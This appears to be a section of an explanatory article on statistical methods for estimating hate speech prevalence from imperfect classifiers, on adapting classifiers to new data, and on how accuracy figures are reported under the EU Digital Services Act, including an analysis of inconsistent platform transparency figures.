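When half the posts are hateful, the classifier's output is very useful, since getting the same precision from hand labeling alone would take over 6,000 labels. But when only 1% are hateful, both basic methods do worse than ignoring the classifier, because its false alarms add more noise than its correct answers remove.

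The last row gives noisy classifier output less weight. *PPI++* (2023) sets this weight automatically, from ignoring the predictions to using them in full. With a rare class and this classifier, the gain over hand labels alone is only about 7%, so someone who has already labelled 2,000 random posts barely needs the classifier to estimate prevalence.

Many researchers also use a classifier's labels to study what predicts hateful posts, such as the poster's age or party. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show that this is risky even with an accurate classifier. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The labeling errors did not cancel out, and the regression treated every label as certain.

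Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each post's label with a corrected value. A model first predicts the probability g that the post is hateful, using the automatic label and other information about the post. If π is the probability that the researcher chose this post for hand labelling, and Y is the hand label (1 or 0), then

corrected value = g + (Y − g) / π for hand-labelled posts, and g for all others

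Suppose g is 0.2 and the researcher labels one such post in 20. An unlabelled post keeps the value 0.2. A labelled post gets 16.2 if it is hateful and −3.8 if it isn't. These values make no sense as labels for single posts, but their average is right on any large set of posts, even if g is badly wrong. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values. The procedure splits the posts into groups and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so that no model predicts labels it was trained on.

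The researcher must know each post's probability of selection, π, which must be above zero. It can vary between posts, so the method works with sampling by score. Labeling only flagged posts breaks the rule, because unflagged posts then have no chance of selection.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 labelling tasks, where the goal was to estimate the share of texts in each class. Each task had 100 hand labels, plus automatic labels from the language model flan-ul2. The table shows bias and typical error, in percentage points, for four of the tasks. For emotion and hate, which have six classes each, the figures are averages over the classes.

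| Task | Model's accuracy | Bias, model's labels alone | Bias, corrected | Typical error, hand labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate | 35.9% | 9.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction removed nearly all the bias, but using the hand labels alone would have done the same. The model's contribution is the difference between the last two columns, and a better model would contribute more. For misinformation, the contribution was equivalent to adding about 35 hand labels to the 100, and for toxicity it was almost nothing.

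The hand labels also have to be right. If annotators apply the wrong definition, these methods will produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The methods don't improve the decision on any single post, so they are useful to a social scientist but not to a moderator who has to decide what to delete.

### Adapting a classifier without sharing data

A moderator needs a classifier that makes better decisions on local posts. Chen and colleagues propose that makers who can't share their training data prepare the classifier for adaptation before releasing it. The maker trains it on several sources and keeps two influences on each prediction apart:

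score for a label = log(share of that label in the source) + evidence from the text

The user then replaces the share with one for the new posts, estimated from 100 to 250 hand labels. This requires no retraining, and the maker doesn't have to reveal any posts.

Chen and colleagues tested this by holding out one source at a time. On five sentiment datasets, including film reviews and tweets about airlines, RoBERTa's accuracy on the unfamiliar source rose from 78.9% to 81.9% with 250 labels. On Amazon reviews from an unfamiliar product category, it stayed at 77.2%. Retraining RoBERTa on the same 250 labels did better, reaching 83.1% on the sentiment datasets and 78.5% on the reviews. But retraining takes more computing power, many commercial services don't allow it, and two teams that retrain the same classifier end up measuring with different ones.

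For classifiers that count words, Chen and colleagues add a second adjustment, which needs no labels. The user subtracts each word's average frequency in the new posts, so that "climate" carries less weight in a collection about climate change. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy on the sentiment datasets from 64.7% to 70.0%.

VADER was right 63.1% of the time on these datasets, whose texts were all either positive or negative. The General Inquirer, a word list from 1962, scored 63.5%. VADER can also label a text "neutral", which would never be correct here, so the test may be somewhat unfair to it.

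With two labels, both adjustments shift every new post's score by the same amount, so they don't change how the posts rank. For the user, this has the same effect as choosing a better threshold. Training the classifier with the adjustments, however, can change what it learns. The adjustments should help when prevalence has changed, but not when the new posts follow a different labelling rule.

Users who adjust a classifier shouldn't measure its accuracy on the same labels they used to adjust it. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the labelled posts in two, adjusting the classifier on one half and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. Users can then use all the labels for the final adjustment.

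### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Soon after the Act was adopted, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" was too vague. Literal accuracy is a poor measure when few posts break the rules, and the Act didn't specify which data to test on or which labels to treat as correct.

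*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addresses part of this objection with a standard template, which has applied to data since 1 July 2025. Services must report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system and describe how they calculated them. Very large platforms (at least 45 million users in the EU) must also break the figures down by official EU language and report every six months. Other services report once a year. Their reports for 2026, their first full year under the template, are due by the end of February 2027. Micro and small firms are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

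The template still leaves each platform to choose its own test posts. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first figures from eight platforms, for July to December 2025. If a platform's three figures come from one test, they also determine what share of the test posts broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall / precision − 2 × recall)

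The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | At most 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | At most 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 75% |
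| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

These platforms can't have run comparable tests. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its systems missed nearly half the violations, so violations must have been very rare in its test. That would fit Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), which put removals at less than 1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. A system that removed nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy. YouTube's recall may be so low because it counts only removals made without human involvement.

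In a test like the one implied for TikTok, removing every post would have been 96% accurate, better than the reported 91.8%. Snapchat's reported accuracy can't come from the same test as its precision of 94% and recall of 95%, because those two figures rule out an accuracy below about 88%. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems or countries. If other platforms did the same, their implied shares of posts that should be removed are unreliable too.

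TikTok's report also shows how hard it is to interpret a single figure. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically, and 97.6% of the automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The table lists the same percentages, with 93.8% as recall and 97.6% as precision. This could be a coincidence, but if TikTok reported the automated share of its removals as recall, the figure leaves out every violation that nobody found, which recall is supposed to take into account.

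TikTok also reported its accuracy by country and not by language, as Trujillo and colleagues point out. For the previous six months, before the common template applied, TikTok (2025) had reported an accuracy of 99.2%. The two accuracy figures alone don't show whether TikTok's systems got worse or TikTok changed the calculation.

Appeals offer a partial check that doesn't depend on which test posts a platform chooses. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a rise in Meta's removals and argues that if the system had started deleting harmless posts, more users would probably have appealed, and more appeals would have succeeded. However, appeals don't reveal missed violations, and many people whose posts are wrongly deleted never appeal.

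The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, to declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used (discussed in Schnurr, 2025, *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*). A tool that sorts comments on a news site would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants by their posts probably would. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Buyers therefore can't assume that a high-risk system already on sale comes with such a declaration.
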